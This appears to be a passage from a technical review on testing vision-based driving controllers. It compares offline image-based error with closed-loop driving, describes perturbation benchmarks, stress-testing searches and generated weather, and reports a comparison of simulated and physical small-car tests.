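The researchers then tried to predict which scenarios would get the same verdict from both tests, so that they could skip the simulated driving for those. After more than 700 scenarios and around 350 hours of simulation, their most accurate rule for predicting agreement was right 71% of the time. It applied to one network, and the rules for the other two were different and less accurate. Someone who skipped the driving based on the most accurate rule would be relying on the wrong verdict in about three cases out of ten.

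### Does a better score mean a better driver?

Even if a pass mark is badly chosen, offline error might still rank controllers correctly. To test this, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks in CARLA, varying the amount of data, the number of layers and the training method. Each network steered through a town while an automatic expert handled throttle and brake, and the researchers recorded how many of 25 trips it completed. They correlated this success rate with the steering error on stored frames, using a town and weather absent from the training data.

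With frames from a single forward camera on an expert's drive, the correlation between mean squared error and success was 0.39 in absolute value. Squaring this shows that the error accounts for about 15% of the variation in success. The researchers had dropped the half of the results with the worst offline scores, which usually lowers a correlation, so the figure applies to choosing among reasonably good networks. For example, two networks both had a mean squared error of 0.0066 in the new town, but one completed 14 of its 25 trips and the other completed one.

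Some other measures did better. The average absolute error reached 0.61, and a measure that checks only whether the network chose left, right or straight correctly reached 0.65. In 12 comparisons of training options, picking the network with the lowest mean squared error identified the one that drove best six times. Picking the network with the fewest frames where the error was large relative to the correct angle identified it ten times.

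Codevilla and colleagues also tried adding up the signed errors over several consecutive frames, weighted by speed. This method is close to the reasoning behind the offset formula and should have separated steady errors from harmless wobble, but to their surprise, it did not improve the correlation. The formula correctly explains how two controllers with the same average error can drive differently, but the effect it describes can't be the main reason offline scores predict driving so poorly.

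Adding frames from two side cameras helped more than changing how the researchers calculated the error. It raised the correlation with mean squared error from 0.54 to 0.77. The 0.54 came from drives in which the researchers had briefly disturbed the expert's steering, so those frames already included some recoveries. The side-camera frames, like those in DAVE-2's training set, call for steering back. This suggests that much of what the ordinary recording lacks is evidence about recovery.

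The study used simulated data. It says the weak correlation should carry over to real roads but does not claim that the exact numbers would. Correlations with failures on a real road, published in 2026, appear below with the tests on a full-size car.

### Newer driving models

Many newer systems plan a path several seconds long instead of returning one steering command. Their offline error is often the average distance between the planned path and the one a human took. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for such systems and found no significant relationship between this error and closed-loop driving scores. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 for seven systems, though the values in their table give −0.14. With only seven systems, a correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to count as significant, so the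 comparison could easily miss a moderate relationship.

A more elaborate offline score predicted driving performance much better. The NAVSIM benchmark scores a planned four-second path on several criteria, including avoiding collisions, staying in the drivable area and making progress along the route. Across eight systems, its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The main exception was SafeDrive, which came third on recorded data and fifth in driving.

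SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight and lost points in simulation for driving too slowly, so its drop in rank does not suggest that it is dangerous. The drop does mean that the 0.90 measures agreement on a mixture of safety and speed. It is not evidence that recorded frames can predict whether a steering controller will stay in its lane.

*DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that recreates real traffic in simulation, also reports mixed results. Of its five systems, the one with the largest offline error also drove worst, but the comparison between UniAD and VAD came out differently in the two kinds of test. Wang and colleagues also cite work at Waymo in which offline error predicted closed-loop failures within one family of network designs, but not across different designs. If that holds for steering controllers, offline error is more reliable for comparing two versions of the same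 network than for choosing between different designs such as DAVE-2 and Chauffeur.

Offline error can also make a good controller look worse than it is. A recording contains only the path that one human took, and according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the usual measures often penalise valid alternatives. A controller that takes a bend slightly wider than the human did, but stays well within its lane, accumulates error on every frame of the bend.

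### Where recorded images are the better tool

Recorded-image tests are faster than driving tests. They need only one pass through the network per frame, whereas a single driving scenario took Ul Haq and colleagues up to 20 or 30 minutes to simulate. Recorded-image tests are also easy to repeat exactly, because there is no simulator timing to control and no battery to recharge. They do not have to run in real time, so testers can use image alterations that are far too slow to apply while a car is driving.

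The frames can also come from a real camera. To check whether simulated images were a fair substitute, Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated sequences to stretches of real footage with similar steering. For Autumn and Komanda, the average error on the two differed by less than 2.5 degrees in about 96% of the pairs. For Chauffeur, the difference was that small in only 66% of the pairs, and in all the others its error was larger on the simulated images. A poor result for Chauffeur in that simulator may therefore be partly due to the simulated images, a problem that testing on real frames avoids.

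Recorded images are also the best way to isolate the network's response. The two frames differ only in the fog, and no tyre, motor or delay affects the command. If a car leaves the road in a foggy run, testers can replay the logged frames with and without fog. If the commands hardly differ, they should look for the cause elsewhere, perhaps in late commands or the steering mechanism.

Developers can also use the same frames to repair a network. Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch with foggy and rainy images, and its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. But they split the altered images at random, and all of them came from one recording, so many test frames were probably nearly identical to frames in the training set. Nobody tested the retrained network by letting it drive, so we don't know whether it would hold its lane better in fog.

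For some systems, testing on recorded frames may be enough. Ul Haq and colleagues give the example of a network that warns the driver but does not control the steering. Its output does not move the car, so its errors cannot build up from one frame to the next.

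## Injecting and searching for unseen conditions in simulation

To find out whether a controller would keep a car in its lane in fog, testers eventually have to let it drive, because recorded images cannot show this. A simulator is the cheapest place to do so, since a crash damages nothing and testers can repeat any run. They can choose the unseen conditions by working through a fixed list of perturbations or by having a program search for conditions that make the controller fail.

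### How PerturbationDrive alters the images

PerturbationDrive is an open-source library that supports both approaches. Lambertenghi and colleagues built it for their 2025 benchmark, and Leonhard and colleagues describe an extended version. The library alters camera frames before they reach the controller, at 30 frames per second. On an Apple M1 processor, most perturbations took less than 10 milliseconds per image. Zoom blur took 95.6 milliseconds, so the researchers dropped it.

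The list of perturbations comes from a search of 2,943 papers, which were ranked by citations and date and read in order until ten in a row added nothing new. This gave 38 types of perturbation, 32 of which are used in the benchmark. The list reflects what researchers tend to try and is not based on records of what cameras encounter on real roads.

A static perturbation alters each frame independently. Real rain and snow move, so the 2026 version adds moving effects in two ways. The first overlays green-screen video of rain, smoke or birds on the camera image. The software makes the green transparent and keeps the video in step with the simulator's frames. The second imitates drops and flakes on the lens with particles, each with a position, size and speed, that drift across the image over many frames.

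This persistence matters because steering errors in one direction take a car out of its lane, while alternating errors largely cancel out. Noise that changes at random from frame to frame may push the steering command left and then right, but a drop that covers the lane line for two seconds can push it the same way the whole time.

The third group is attention-guided. The software uses GradCAM to estimate which pixels most influenced the network's output, then alters only those pixels. Testers can also alter the least influential pixels, or the same number chosen at random, for comparison. If the car fails only when the most influential pixels change, testers learn which part of the image the controller depends on, but not how often rain would cause the failure, because real drops land anywhere on the lens.

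### What the top intensity level means

For static perturbations, the highest level lies just below the point at which three assessors could no longer choose a driving action. A failure at that level is therefore evidence that the controller could not handle an image that still contained enough information for a person to decide how to steer.

But it doesn't follow that a human driver would have completed the run. The assessors were looking at images, not steering a moving car, and they judged whether they could choose an action, not whether it would be the right one. One perturbation, for example, shifts the whole image sideways. A person can still make out the road, but anyone who steers by the shifted image will drive off-centre. A network that reads the image perfectly would do the same, so failures under this perturbation are weak evidence against a network.

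The levels also lack physical units. Level 3 fog is a program setting that nobody has matched to a visibility in metres. Testers also cannot assume that level 3 fog and level 3 noise are equally hard. The five levels for moving effects are not even tied to human judgement, because they just run from 20% to 100% opacity.

### Results of the 2025 benchmark

The benchmark covers two systems, SegFormer and DAVE-2. SegFormer labels each pixel of an image with a class such as road or vehicle, and the researchers tested it on stored frames from a synthetic dataset. DAVE-2 drove in closed loop, controlling both steering and speed, in the Udacity and Donkey Car simulators, the latter of which includes a virtual version of a 1:16-scale car. It drove ten roads at five levels of each perturbation, or 50 runs per perturbation in each simulator.

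A run could fail in two ways. "Out of road" means that the car left its lane. "Out of time" means that it had not finished after 200 seconds. (The benchmark abbreviates the second to OT, which is easy to misread as "out of track".)

| Category | Runs per simulator | Failures in Udacity | Failures in Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 250 | 32 (13%) | 3 (1%) |
| Blur | 200 | 19 (10%) | 8 (4%) |
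| Weather and light | 250 | 82 (33%) | 36 (14%) |
| Distortion | 200 | 46 (23%) | 9 (5%) |
| Shifting and scaling | 100 | 55 (55%) | 45 (45%) |
| Graphic patterns | 250 | 39 (16%) | 44 (18%) |
| Colour and tone | 400 | 153 (38%) | 99 (25%) |
| All | 1,650 | 426 (26%) | 244 (15%) |

These totals add up the paper's results for single perturbations and count increased and decreased saturation separately. With unaltered images, DAVE-2 completed all ten roads in both simulators.

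About a quarter of the failures were timeouts. Increased saturation in Donkey Car caused 27 of these and no lane departures. A car that crawls along the road is a different hazard from one that leaves its lane. If only lane departures count, the failure rates fall to 19% in Udacity and 11% in Donkey Car.

The paper does not list results for each intensity level, but readers can often work them out from the average success rate and measure of spread it gives for each perturbation. The paper labels the spread a standard deviation, but the values fit ten times the variance in the number of roads completed per level. For fog in Udacity, only one set of whole numbers fits both figures: 10, 10, 6, 1 and 0 roads completed, presumably in order of rising intensity. For sharpening it is 10, 10, 9, 1 and 0, and for swapped colours 9, 3, 0, 0 and 0.

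The car almost always passed in thin fog and almost always failed in thick fog, so the 54% average for fog is misleading if it suggests that the car failed about half the time regardless of density. Testing only up to level 2 would have made the car seem robust, while testing only at level 5 would have made it seem useless. The level at which the car starts to fail is more informative than the average.

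A perturbation can also change how the car drives without causing a failure. Black zigzag lines caused no failures in either simulator, but in Udacity the driving jitter rose from 2.8% to 17.4%. With Poisson noise, a kind of image grain, the Udacity car completed all 50 runs in an average of 50 seconds instead of 97. Driving nearly twice as fast did not count as a failure because neither failure label covers speeding.

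Results often differed between the two simulators. With synthetic snow, DAVE-2 completed 30% of its runs in Udacity and 96% in Donkey Car. With altered contrast, it completed 90% in Udacity and 52% in Donkey Car. Lambertenghi and colleagues point to the car models, since Udacity simulates wheel friction and Donkey Car moves the vehicle directly. But the images also differ, and each simulator had its own trained network, so the experiment cannot separate these causes. A list of the most dangerous perturbations from one simulator may not hold in another.

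SegFormer's results differ again, with noise lowering its score far more than snow did. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class divided by their combined area, so 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.66 on unaltered images. Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) lowered that to 0.41, and to 0.21 at its worst level. Snow lowered it only to 0.64. SegFormer and DAVE-2 are different networks with different tasks, so comparing this result with DAVE-2's failures in snow can't show that stored images missed the danger.

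### Training on the test conditions

Developers who find that a controller fails in fog will usually fine-tune it on foggy images. Fog is then no longer an unseen condition for that controller, so the fog filter can't test how it handles a new condition.

The remedy is to reserve a different kind of condition for the final test. Lambertenghi and colleagues did a version of this. They had DAVE-2 drive two new roads in the Udacity simulator under perturbations at all five levels, while an automatic expert recorded the correct commands without controlling the car. This is close to DAgger, the training method described earlier. They then fine-tuned the network with one pass through the new data and tested it in weather and light that the simulator renders itself.

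| Condition | Roads completed before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 9 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Fog | 2 | 8 |
| Rain | 6 | 11 |
| Snow | 5 | 11 |
| Dawn | 8 | 9 |
| Moonshine | 3 | 11 |
| Starry | 3 | 11 |
| Dark or overcast | 7 | 12 |

(The paper prints a success rate of 5% for dark or overcast conditions before fine-tuning, but its seven failures on 14 roads make that 50%.)

Across the seven altered conditions, the network completed 34 of 98 runs before fine-tuning and 73 after. Part of this gain is unrelated to weather, because the network also improved in nominal conditions. One way to allow for this is to count only failures beyond the nominal number, which fell from 29 before fine-tuning to four after. Most of the gain therefore seems specific to the altered conditions.

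It is less clear that the perturbations caused the improvement, because fine-tuning also added new roads and new examples of recovery. The researchers report no network fine-tuned on the same roads with clear images, a comparison that would show how much the altered images contributed. The network also drove less smoothly after fine-tuning, with nominal jitter rising from 2.3% to 5.2%.

The rendered fog and snow were only new versions of familiar conditions, because the library's perturbations include filters for fog, snow and brightness. A stricter test would fine-tune the controller on noise, blur and patterns alone, then evaluate its driving in rendered weather. Fog was still the hardest condition after fine-tuning, which suggests that the fog filter is a poor substitute for the simulator's fog.

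A held-back condition also wears out. If developers look at the result, retrain and test again, they begin to choose networks that do well in that condition, even though its images never enter the training set. The last test before a release therefore needs a condition that nobody has used to make decisions. (Fine-tuning results from a real road appear below, with the tests on a full-size car.)

### Adaptive stress testing

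A fixed list can't reveal a failure that requires an unusual sequence of disturbances, and trying every sequence would take too long. Julian and colleagues instead searched for such sequences with adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Here the program controls the disturbances instead of the car, and it gets the most reward when it makes the controller fail with disturbances that are as likely as possible.

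At each step, the program observes the state of the simulation, s, and chooses a disturbance, a, to which a model assigns a likelihood p(a). The reward is

- 0 if the vehicle has failed
- log p(a) if the run continues
- −α − β · d if the run ends without a failure, where d measures how far the vehicle was from failing

Because α and β are very large, the program first learns to produce any failure. After that, it can improve its total only by raising the sum of log p(a). This is the same as raising the product of the likelihoods, which is the likelihood of the whole sequence if the steps are independent.

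The controller had steered a simulated Cessna through 400 nominal taxi runs without a failure. It receives a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels once a second while the aircraft rolls at 5 metres per second. A run fails if the aircraft strays more than 10 metres from the centreline.

Each image has 128 pixels, too many for the search program to adjust one by one. Julian and colleagues instead limited the changes with a single number, δ, the most that any pixel may change on a scale from 0 to 1. Given δ, a verification tool called Marabou computes the pixel changes that shift the rudder command as far as possible in a given direction. The search program then only has to choose the direction and δ, second by second.

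When the search could push only at full strength left or full strength right, it found no failure at δ = 0.027. At 0.028 it found one that took 26 steps. At 0.04, pushing in one direction was enough to take the aircraft off the taxiway in 11 steps. At 0.035 a constant push was too weak, but the search found a sequence that turned the aircraft first right and then sharply left, so that it swung off the taxiway, a manoeuvre that a list of fixed perturbations would not include.

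The search also led to an explanation of the failure. The aircraft had crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes, where the network was easier to fool. When the researchers replayed the disturbances from other starting points, the aircraft reached the edge only if it crossed in a gap. The disturbances are artificial, but worn paint could presumably create similar gaps, and developers can add such images to the training data.

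The likelihoods deserve less trust, partly because they can only rank sequences of equal length. The reported scores fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, and they rank the 11-step failure at δ = 0.04 as likelier than the 26-step failure at 0.028, with scores of −98 and −126. But each step also adds a constant that depends on the unit of brightness. If brightness is measured from 0 to 1, as in the study's formula, the same sequences score about −47 and −6, which reverses their order. The likelihoods also assume that steps are independent, which is doubtful for real disturbances, since dirt on a lens stays there from one frame to the next.

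### Evolving difficult tests and mapping the boundary

Evolutionary search varies the whole test instead of the disturbance at each step. *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (Moghadam, Borg and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. A program starts with a random set of tests and scores each one, for example by how far the car strayed from the lane centre. It keeps the best tests, combines parts of them into new ones, makes small random changes and repeats.

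In PerturbationDrive, a test consists of four numbers: the number of turns in the road, their average sharpness, the type of perturbation and its intensity. By default, the search keeps 75 candidates and runs for 50 generations. It might combine the sharp bends of one candidate with the fog of another and find a failure that neither condition causes alone. The 2025 benchmark used a fixed set of ten roads, so it could not search for such combinations systematically.

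This kind of search works best when small changes to a number have small effects. Intensity meets that condition, but perturbation types such as "fog" and "blur" have no natural order. Leonhard and colleagues therefore ranked 49 perturbations by how much they degraded DAVE-2's driving in 2,450 scenarios, and the search treats the rank as a number. The ranking may not suit another controller, given how much the two simulators disagreed. A poor ranking would make the search less efficient but wouldn't invalidate the failures it found. The researchers describe the search but don't report its results.

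Another approach is to map where a controller is safe instead of searching for its worst failure. He, Yu and colleagues did this in *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* for a different taxiing controller, supplied by an industrial partner. Their tool fits a statistical model to completed runs and chooses the next run where the model's predictions are uncertain, particularly near the boundary between safe and unsafe settings. In the map for camera brightness and contrast, that boundary is curved, so separate limits on brightness and contrast would not describe it well.

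The tool also moved a small black square across the image to imitate dirt on the lens. In most positions the square had little effect on the steering, but near the horizon and the front wheel it badly degraded it. Testing only one position could therefore have shown either a small effect or a large one.

Using the same framework, the researchers found that the network's success rate depended on the time of day. The developers had trained the network on images from 9 am, and its success rate stayed high until about 1 pm, then fell sharply because the aircraft's wing began to cast a shadow on the runway. The researchers found this failure by varying an ordinary simulator setting. None of the perturbations in the 2025 benchmark imitates a wing shadow.

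### What a search can establish

A failure found by search proves that at least one set of conditions within the stated limits makes this controller fail in this simulator, which is enough to refute a claim that it never does. If the simulator is deterministic, anyone can replay the run and check.

The number of failures found does not measure how often the controller fails. A search concentrates on conditions where failure is likely, so 40 failures in 100 runs chosen by the search do not imply a 40% failure rate on any road. A better search will also find more failures in the same controller.

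A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. In the taxiing study, Julian and colleagues repeated their search at δ = 0.035 but replaced Marabou with random sampling, trying 5,000 random patterns at each step and using the one with the largest effect. The aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres from the centreline. Someone who had run only this version might have called the controller robust at that level, although the Marabou search had found patterns that drove the aircraft off the taxiway.

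Moghadam and colleagues provide similar evidence from a comparison of search tools on the driving agent built into the BeamNG simulator. They present finding at least one failure in every experiment as a distinctive feature of their new tools. This implies that some competing tools found no failures in some experiments, even though they tested the same agent and it could fail.

The formula for clean runs does not apply to a search, because it assumes independent runs and a search chooses each run based on earlier ones. Testers who want a failure rate should drive a separate set of random runs after the search. To show that no failure exists within the limits, they would need formal verification.

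### Weather from generative models

Searches can only use conditions that someone has programmed into the simulator, but image generators can add others. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used diffusion models, which create or edit images by removing noise step by step, guided by a text description. Given the instruction "change season to autumn", a model turns a frame from the Udacity simulator into an autumn scene.

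One study compared three methods of editing driving images. Instruction editing may change any part of the image. Inpainting keeps the road's pixels and repaints everything else. The third method inpaints the image and then refines all of it, and human judges found its results the most realistic.

A generator may also move the road, and a car that follows the image correctly will then crash. To catch this, Baresi and colleagues had a second network mark the road in the original and generated images, and they discarded the generated image if the two roads did not match closely enough. They compared these decisions with human judgements on 87 pairs of images. People judged that the road had changed in three of the 51 pairs the check had accepted. The paper reports this as 3% of all pairs, but it is 6% of the accepted pairs, which is the relevant figure for someone who relies on the accepted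 images.

The diffusion models were also slow, taking 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image, and consecutive frames could look very different. The simulator can pause while it waits for each image, but pausing does not make the frames more consistent. The researchers therefore trained a smaller network for each condition to imitate the diffusion model. These networks took 12.3 milliseconds per image and gave more consistent results.

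They then tested DAVE-2, Chauffeur, Epoch and a newer design based on a vision transformer in nine generated conditions, such as summer, desert, dust storm and night. The four networks failed 600 times in 108 runs, compared with 31 failures in the simulator's built-in weather and light settings. The ratio overstates how much harder each generated condition was, because these conditions were also tested in more runs.

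The method of generation made a large difference:

| Network | Instruction editing | Inpainting | Inpainting with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 107 | 12 | 4 |
| Chauffeur | 104 | 11 | 14 |
| Epoch | 151 | 41 | 28 |
| Vision transformer | 49 | 33 | 46 |
| All failures | 411 | 97 | 92 |

More than two-thirds of the failures came from instruction editing, which the judges rated least realistic. Many of them may be reactions to oddities that no real camera would record. For DAVE-2, the most realistic method caused only four failures in nine conditions. The vision transformer, however, failed almost as often on the most realistic images as on the least realistic ones, so unrealistic pictures alone are unlikely to explain its failures.

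Generated weather also changes only the image, so the simulated tyres grip as usual. Baresi and colleagues left out rain and snow because a slippery road might call for different steering. When they retrained the controllers with generated images, failures in the simulator's own conditions fell by 35% on average, and by up to 82% in fog. They do not specify which generated conditions they used for retraining. Fog was on their longer list of 52, so the controllers may already have seen it in training.

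Later work varies the method. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes tests of a DAVE-2 network on stored simulator frames altered by a newer diffusion model. *GSRAIN* (2026) adds rain to three-dimensional scenes reconstructed from recordings of real traffic. A larger driving model drives through each scene in closed loop, in clear weather and at three intensities of rain, with the clear run as the baseline.

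### Larger driving models

That larger model is UniAD, which takes camera images and plans a path through traffic. Models of this kind are hard to test in two stages because they often fail the first. UniAD had the best closed-loop result of the five systems in *DriveE2E*, with a success rate of 47%. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a state-of-the-art success rate of 72% on the CARLA benchmark Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive's routes are only about 150 metres long, though each contains a dangerous situation, and the models had already trained in the test towns.

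If a model fails more than a quarter of its routes in ordinary conditions, a failure in fog is weak evidence that the fog caused it. Testers can avoid this problem by keeping only the routes that the model completes several times with clear images, then repeating those routes with altered images. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) includes a similar comparison that changes the traffic instead of the weather. UniAD and another model, VAD, both passed in steady traffic but did worse when nearby vehicles behaved aggressively. Fail2Drive, a benchmark described in *BLUE* (2026), includes 100 standard routes and 100 rare, difficult ones.

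Baresi and colleagues also tried their generated conditions on InterFuser, a larger system that combines three cameras with a laser scanner. In ten CARLA scenarios with unaltered images, InterFuser committed no traffic violations and completed 84% of the route on average. Other vehicles blocking junctions kept it from completing more. With the generated conditions, it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles. The researchers call this evaluation preliminary.

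Many studies of corrupted images and larger models still rely on recorded data. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) applies corruptions at three levels to models that combine vision and language. In one set of results, the error in the planned path was about 0.4 metres at the two lower levels of darkness and 0.91 metres at the highest, which is another threshold, although no vehicle moved in the test.

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, tried to repair such models during use by changing an average of 0.11% of the network's parameters as new images arrive. Under severe corruption, the method recovered 36% of the lost accuracy in the planned path and reversed 30% of the increase in collisions, again mainly on recorded data. If a car used this method on the road, its weights would differ from those used in the nominal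 runs, so testers would have to show that the adaptation does no harm in normal driving.

The software around a large model can also distort a closed-loop test. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), Bench2Drive's default controller can replace a model's steering with an angle towards the next target point on the route. In a fog test, the car might then stay in its lane because the benchmark's software, not the model, is steering it. Testers can check for this by blacking out the camera. If the car still follows the road, its steering does not depend on the images.

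## The same perturbations in a simulator and on a small physical car

Simulated tests are useful if a physical car would pass and fail in the same conditions. Testers can check this by applying the same perturbations in a simulator and on a physical car, then comparing each pair of outcomes. Stocco and colleagues did so in *Mind the Gap!* (2021), which they presented as the first study to compare simulated and physical testing of complete self-driving systems. That claim is a little too broad, because Fremont, Kim and colleagues had already used simulation to choose tests for a full-size Lincoln and a pedestrian dummy, then run them on a closed track, in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). But their car used a laser scanner and separate programs for perception and planning, and they did not alter its sensor data.

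### The car and its virtual copy

The small car is a Donkey Car, an electric model that runs open-source driving software. It drives on a track 52 centimetres wide, where three of the four bends turn right. To copy the track, the researchers imported a high-resolution photograph of it into the simulator. They matched the virtual camera's height, field of view and frame rate to the real one's, and calibrated the real steering so that full lock was 25 degrees on both cars. They tested the six controllers from the 50-lap baseline: one DAVE-2, one Chauffeur and one Epoch network each for the simulator and the physical car.

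The perturbations were 19 standard image effects, covering noise, blur, weather, light and loss of resolution, each at five intensity levels. Every network drove one lap with each effect at each level, for a total of 285 laps in the simulator and 285 on the physical car. Another 72 laps tested adversarial perturbations, bringing the total to 642.

### Finding the car's position from its images

A simulator always has the exact position of its car. The physical car recorded only images, steering and throttle, so the researchers had to estimate its cross-track error from the images:

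1. In the simulator, the car drove five laps along five different lines: the centre, the two borders and the lines halfway between. This produced 5,362 images with known cross-track errors.
2. CycleGAN, an image-translation network, made each simulated image look as if the real camera had taken it. It learns from two unpaired collections of images, so nobody had to match simulated and real pictures by position.
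3. A separate network learned to estimate cross-track error from the translated images, which kept their original labels.
4. The researchers then gave that network real images from the physical car.

To check the estimates, they placed the car by hand on the same five lines and recorded 6,638 images. The average error was 2.34 centimetres, or between 4 and 5% of the track's width.

That is accurate enough to describe the car's path, but less adequate for deciding whether the car has left the track. The border of the track (2 on the study's scale) and the off-road limit (2.22) are only about 2.6 centimetres apart. The training images went no further than 2, so the network had to extrapolate to detect a car beyond the limit. The accuracy check also used a stationary car, whose images have no motion blur. A car that leaves the track and stays off is still easy to recognise, but these weaknesses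 could cause brief excursions to be missed or falsely detected.

The scoring separates the two kinds of failure. The researchers divided the track into five sectors, numbered s = 0 to 4, and gave each lap a severity score:

- 0 if the car stayed on the track
- 1 + (5 − s) if it left the track in sector s but recovered
- 10 + (5 − s) if it left in sector s and could not get back

Failures early in the lap therefore score higher. The large step between the two formulas is a convention that affects any average, so counts of outcomes are easier to interpret. Stocco and colleagues report that average severity was 37% higher on the physical car for DAVE-2, 29% higher for Chauffeur and 2% higher for Epoch.

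### Similar steering, different paths

With unaltered images, the researchers found no significant difference between steering commands in the simulator and on the physical car for any design. Cross-track errors did differ significantly, and the effect was large for Chauffeur, small for DAVE-2 and negligible for Epoch. The physical car took sharper angles and corrected its steering more often. Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images are noisier and that the physical steering mechanism responds with a delay that is absent in the simulator.

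Similar distributions of steering commands can produce different paths because a distribution shows how often each command occurs but not when. For example, a car that turns into every bend slightly late issues the same commands but follows a different line. Measurement may also explain part of the difference in paths, since the simulator's positions were exact and the physical car's were estimates.

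Uncertainty was also significantly higher on the physical car than in the simulator for all three network designs, though for DAVE-2 the difference was negligible in size. The researchers measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which computes the steering command for an image several times, each time with a different random selection of the network's units switched off. The more the commands vary, the higher the uncertainty. The researchers used 64 repetitions per image in the simulator and 16 on the car, where memory was limited.

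### How often the outcomes matched

The severity scores were equal in 165 of the 285 pairs of perturbed laps (58%), worse on the physical car in 76 (27%) and worse in simulation in 44 (15%). For Epoch, however, more pairs were worse in simulation (16) than on the car (11).

Requiring equal scores is strict in one respect, because two cars that leave the track for good in neighbouring sectors count as a mismatch. At high intensity it is lenient, since both cars may leave the track almost immediately, and so score the same, even if the simulator is poor.

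The totals for each type of perturbation show where the physical car did worse:

| Perturbation | Laps in each world | Left for good in simulation | Left for good on the physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 39 (65%) | 41 (68%) |
| Blur | 75 | 36 (48%) | 57 (76%) |
| Weather | 60 | 50 (83%) | 49 (82%) |
| Light | 45 | 21 (47%) | 36 (80%) |
| Loss of resolution | 45 | 6 (13%) | 8 (18%) |
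| All | 285 | 152 (53%) | 191 (67%) |

Blur and light account for 36 of the 39 additional departures. With the other three types, the physical car completed more clean laps than the simulated one, 59 against 49. So the paper's conclusion that failures are more frequent and more severe in the real world holds for only some perturbations. A real camera may already add some blur and uneven exposure, so the same filter would produce a worse image, but the study did not test this.

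*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) recommends looking for rankings that change between simulation and reality. Here the three designs ranked the same by clean laps in both, with DAVE-2 best and Epoch worst, but the ranking of perturbations changed. Noise was the second most dangerous type in simulation and only the fourth on the physical car, so a developer who relied on the simulator might have worked on noise before blur or light.

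### False confidence and false alarms

In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of misleading simulator results. False confidence arises when the simulator misses failures that occur on the real vehicle, while false alarms are simulated failures that do not occur on the real vehicle. False confidence is the greater safety concern.

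Of the 86 perturbed tests that passed in simulation, 25 (29%) failed on the physical car. In 21 of those, the car left the track and did not recover. (The 86 come from the paper's table on test selection. Its main results table gives 88 passes, and the two tables differ slightly for every network.)

False alarms, in which the car failed in simulation but the physical car completed a clean lap, were rarer. The physical car completed 79 clean laps, and 61 of them matched a pass in simulation. The other 18 were false alarms, or 9% of the 199 tests that failed in simulation. The pass or fail verdicts agreed in about 85% of the pairs. Always predicting that the physical car would fail would have been right in 72%, because so many of the perturbations were strong enough to make it fail.

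The 85% figure, or 58% for equal scores, is hard to judge because each network drove each combination only once in the simulator and once on the physical car. Nobody knows how often the physical car would have matched its own result on a second attempt.

Fremont and colleagues did repeat their tests, and the results varied widely. One case that was unsafe in simulation was unsafe in two of its four track runs. In another, the smallest distance between the car and the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs, perhaps partly because someone had to trigger the dummy by hand. Across all their tests, cases that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe in five of eight track runs, and cases that were safe in simulation were safe in 14 of 15. Some of the 120 mismatches in *Mind the Gap!* probably come from this kind of variation, which a perfect simulator would not remove.

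### Adversarial perturbations

With image patterns crafted to mislead the network, 20 of the 36 pairs had equal scores in simulation and on the physical car, and the other 16 had worse scores in simulation. Stocco and colleagues conclude that developers can reliably run these tests in simulation alone.

The evidence for that advice is weak. DAVE-2 received the worst possible score on all 12 of its simulated laps, so the physical car could not have done worse. Only four of the 36 simulated laps were passes, all by Chauffeur. The physical car also passed those four tests, but four laps by one design give little support for the general claim that a pass in simulation carries over to the physical car.

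Chauffeur, by contrast, failed eight of its 12 laps in simulation but none on the physical car. Developers who tested only in simulation could spend time repairing a weakness that the physical car did not show, at least on this track.

### Using uncertainty to choose physical tests

A lap takes about eight seconds, but the researchers estimate that a physical test takes five minutes on average. Repeating only the tests that passed in simulation but are likely to fail on the physical car would save time. The researchers tried a simple rule that would repeat a test on the car if the network's uncertainty in simulation was above the median. Since they had already run every test both in simulation and on the car, they could see which failures the rule would have missed.

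| Design | Passed in simulation | Failures among tests chosen for the car | Failures among tests skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 37 | 14 of 18 | 2 of 19 |
| Chauffeur | 30 | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Epoch | 19 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 86 | 21 of 42 | 4 of 44 |

The rule halved the number of physical tests to 42 and still found 21 of the 25 failures. The same number of tests chosen at random would have found about 12. The rule works because a network can stay on the track while its commands are unstable, and a little more disturbance on the real car is enough to make it fail.

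The paper puts the missed failures at "just 5%", which is four out of all 86 tests. Those four are 16% of the 25 failures. All four were laps on which the car left the track and did not return.

Most of the evidence for the rule comes from DAVE-2. For Chauffeur, a split at least as favourable would arise by chance about 11% of the time, and Epoch had only one failure. The paper also overstates the time saved, giving nearly 13 hours when skipping 44 five-minute tests saves 3.7. Its figures are consistent with 100 tests per network, but the rule applied to only 19 to 37.

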